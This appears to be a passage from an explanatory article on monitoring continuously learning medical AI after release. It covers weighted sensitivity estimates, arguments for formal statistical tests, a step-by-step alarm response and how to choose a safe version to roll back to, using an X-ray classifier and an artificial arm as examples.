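Take 2,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. The program flags 450, including 180 with the disease, and clears 1,550, including 20 with it. The hospitals test everyone it flagged and a random fifth of the rest, 310 patients, and find about four missed cases. Each of these stands for five, so the estimated sensitivity is

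180 / (180 + 4 × 5) = 0.90

Without the weights, it would be 180/184, or 0.98. The estimate is still imprecise, because the sample could easily have contained two missed cases or six, which would give 0.95 or 0.86. The hospitals can improve it by sampling more of the patients who scored just below the threshold or whom v0 would have flagged. They have to give every patient some chance of selection and record that chance.

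### Is formal monitoring worth the cost?

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that current checks on medical AI are mostly manual, irregular and late. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have had plans they didn't publish.

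Under one proposal, manufacturers would first test whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin, and finally which patients the fall affects. Each test would have a known error rate, so a regulator could judge the evidence. But this order doesn't suit a product that keeps learning. Its own updates can lower its performance while the data stay the same, so the first test would give no reason to run the second. The manufacturer therefore has to test performance regularly, whether or not the data have changed.

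The main objection is that diagnoses are expensive. In the sampling example, the hospitals had to test 310 patients whom the program had cleared, and their estimate was still imprecise. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that labels are often late, expensive or unavailable, and list this as an open problem. They also note that statistical tests lose power on complex data such as images.

This is a good argument against expecting quick answers, but not against formal tests. Informal monitoring needs the same diagnoses, and nobody knows how often informal monitoring is wrong. As Kore and colleagues suggest, the manufacturer can save money by using the cheap signals to decide when to pay for more diagnoses. It still needs some diagnoses every month, because the cheap signals miss some changes altogether.

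Dolin and colleagues argue that a continuously learning model still needs monitoring, even though it adjusts to changes by itself. They reason that such a model needs frequent labels, as monitoring does, that its changing versions are hard to audit, and that without an outside test it can follow random noise and lose accuracy unnoticed.

### Responding to an alarm

The manufacturer should decide on its response before release and rehearse it. For the X-ray classifier, the steps could be:

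1. Stop learning. The manufacturer halts all training and updates, so that the model can't change during the investigation or learn from more faulty data.
2. Preserve the evidence. It copies the current version with its settings, the training data for each version, and the recent X-rays with the scores from v0 and the current version.
3. Protect patients. It returns to an earlier version or withdraws the program. If the fault could be serious, it withholds results until it has decided, as Cardoso and colleagues recommend for individual outputs that fail a check.
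4. Find the cause. It compares v0 with the current version, looks for new equipment or diagnostic rules, and has experts check a sample of the diagnoses.
5. Inform users. Hospitals need to know which version was at fault, on which dates, for which patients, and what they are using now. The law may also require a report to the regulator.
6. Re-examine affected patients. The manufacturer runs the restored version on the X-rays taken since the trouble began, and radiologists read those that the faulty version cleared and the restored one flags.

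The last step won't find patients whom both versions missed. If the faulty version did badly on patients with pacemakers, for example, radiologists should read all of those patients' X-rays.

The monitoring plan will produce some false alarms, which affects how drastic the first response should be. Even a weak signal justifies stopping the learning if the product can go a month without it, because doing so causes little disruption. Withdrawing the program could harm patients if radiologists have come to depend on it, so it needs stronger evidence unless leaving the program in use could cause severe harm.

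### Choosing the version to restore

The most recent version that passed its acceptance test isn't necessarily safe to return to. In the cumulative-sum example, data from month 6's patients triggered the alarm, but their diagnoses weren't complete until month 9, when hospitals were using v9. The total had last been at zero in month 2, so every version from v3 onwards is suspect, and v2 is the latest one we can reasonably consider good.

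Before restoring v2, the manufacturer has to test it on current patients. Suppose the three candidates have these sensitivities on the latest confirmed cases, under two different causes:

| Version | Wrong labels entered the training data | Hospitals installed new scanners |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| v2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| v9 (in use) | 0.84 | 0.83 |

In the first case, the model has changed for the worse and rollback works. The manufacturer restores v2, or v0 if it can't be sure that v2 learned from clean data. It also has to remove the wrong labels, or the next round of training will recreate the fault.

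In the second case, rollback would make things worse, because v9 has partly adapted to the new scanners and v0 would miss another five of every 100 patients with the disease. But v9 is also below the minimum of 0.87, so the manufacturer should withdraw the program from hospitals with the new scanners until a corrected version passes the acceptance test. Hospitals with the old scanners can keep using an earlier version if it still meets the limits there.

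Rollback can also fail for technical reasons. Even with all its saved settings and software, an old model may not be able to read files in a format that the hospitals adopted later. The manufacturer can find such problems in advance by restoring an old version on a test system every few months.

v0 may be almost useless for a device that adapts to one person. An artificial arm that returns to v0, for example, no longer recognises its wearer's muscle signals. The manufacturer therefore needs to save copies of each wearer's model and restore the last one that worked well. If the wearer's muscles have changed since then, that copy may not work either, in which case the wearer will need a new training session before using the arm again.
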